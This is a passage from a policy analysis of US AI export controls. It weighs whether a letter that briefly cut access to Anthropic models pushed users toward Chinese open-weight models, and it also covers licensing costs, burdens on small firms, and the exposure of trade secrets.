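James Lewis, in a commentary for CEPA, a Washington think tank on European policy, says doubts about American reliability are justified. He says European and Asian customers are looking for less erratic suppliers, and he expects them to turn to China rather than Europe. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, is more cautious in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. He describes a choice between American models that customers could lose access to at any time and open or domestic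 models that are a step behind and carry their own risks. He thinks some countries may accept the weaker models for the sake of control.

Rivals saw a chance to win customers. The day after the letter, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business, anywhere, could download it and run it on its own hardware. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The American company Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate". These companies had products to sell, but their advertising suggests they expected buyers to care about access.

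The letter may well have prompted the advertising, but Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 in a day, so the letter at most brought forward the release of a model that was already built. Graylin and Rosenwasser nevertheless treat the releases as responses to the letter. They also mention that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think build on Alibaba's Qwen, but both countries chose Qwen in 2025, so the letter can't have caused that.

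Their best usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. The two percentages may have different bases, but the increase is clearly large. Graylin and Rosenwasser published the second figure on 1 July, less than three weeks after the letter, so most of the increase came before the letter.

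If the Chinese share of usage had grown steadily over those 18 months or so, it would have gained about three percentage points a month. A similar gain after June would therefore not be evidence that the letter mattered. To find the letter's effect, a researcher would have to show that growth sped up and rule out other causes, such as GLM-5.2, which was cheaper to run than the closed models.

OpenRouter's data also cover only part of the market. Its users have already chosen a service that makes switching easy, and its figures exclude customers such as a bank that buys directly from Anthropic or through a cloud company. It counts tokens, so a developer who runs a cheap model on many documents can outweigh a company that pays far more for a few difficult answers.

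Contracts would be better evidence, especially cancelled ones or new ones that require a backup supplier, but neither Lewis nor Graylin and Rosenwasser give figures for these. Large customers also take time to switch models, and few could have done so in the 18 days the requirement lasted. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. The claim that the letter drove users to Chinese models is therefore unproven, although it is reasonable to think it gave customers who were already considering those models another reason to switch.

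### What the sales figures leave out

Export controls are meant to prevent some sales. BIS says the previous administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly for the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and the telecommunications company Huawei. BIS says it granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. Suppliers lost business as a result, but the list is meant to restrict sales to those companies. A survey that counts every lost sale as a cost doesn't show whether the refusals were worthwhile.

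A control could also pay for itself by preserving a technical lead. Suppose a developer earns an extra $4 billion a year because its model is better than its rivals', and a licence rule costs it $500 million a year in foreign profit. The developer gains overall if each year of the rule delays its rivals by more than a month and a half. The country may gain more than the developer if the lead also helps its armed forces or other industries.

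This argument is strongest for weights and training methods, which a rival could copy or study, and weaker for API access. Keeping a rival laboratory from collecting a model's answers may protect the lead, but denying access to a foreign hospital doesn't, and it removes revenue that could pay for the next model. Revenue growth at American AI companies wouldn't show that controls are harmless, because a company in a fast-growing market can lose share while its sales rise.

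Clear licences might reassure foreign customers. A bank could plan around a four-year licence that officials could withdraw only for stated reasons, and it would be more certain of its access than Anthropic's customers were in June. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without their own frontier developers negotiate guarantees of access. But American rules currently let BIS revise or revoke a licence without notice, so a licence alone doesn't guarantee access. The exporters in the CSIS survey mostly complained about long reviews and a lack of transparency. Officials could speed up reviews and be more transparent without giving up the power to refuse a licence.

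### Large companies and small ones

Compliance has fixed costs, which weigh more on small companies. An export specialist who costs $200,000 a year takes up 4 per cent of revenue at a company with sales of $5 million, but 0.002 per cent at one with sales of $10 billion. Timura and Toussaint (2026) say in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that BIS's rule on subsidiaries of listed companies, which took effect on one day's notice, was especially hard on small and medium-sized firms without sophisticated compliance programmes.

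Delay favours large companies too, since they can hire help and wait longer for payment. Several firms told CSIS that they had paid law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application. CSIS notes that this puts smaller firms at a disadvantage, but its survey can't measure how large the disadvantage is because 94 per cent of respondents had more than 500 employees.

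Rules for AI models can spare small developers by applying only above a high threshold of training compute. Few companies can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, and those that can are also able to pay for lawyers. Small companies are more exposed as customers than as developers. Legion LegalTech, which had built its software on Fable 5, lost access to the model because of a letter sent to someone else. A reporting duty on the developer would not have cost Legion anything directly.

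### Trade secrets

Licence applications and reports can both reveal a company's customers, prices and technical plans. American law restricts what BIS may release, but BIS can give detailed licensing information to Congress and its auditors, or disclose it if officials decide this is in the national interest. BIS also shares many applications with the other departments that review them, so people the exporter doesn't deal with see its secrets.

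A licence application usually reveals more about a single deal than regular reports do, because officials need enough detail to decide whether to allow the deal, but regular reports can reveal more about the business as a whole. Someone who obtained two years of a developer's sales reports could see which customers it had won and lost. A notice filed before a release can also disclose a product or partnership that the company hasn't announced.

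Legal confidentiality doesn't protect a company from hackers or from an official who later works for a competitor. A government can limit the damage by collecting less information and by having inspectors examine the most sensitive details, such as the security of weights, on site.
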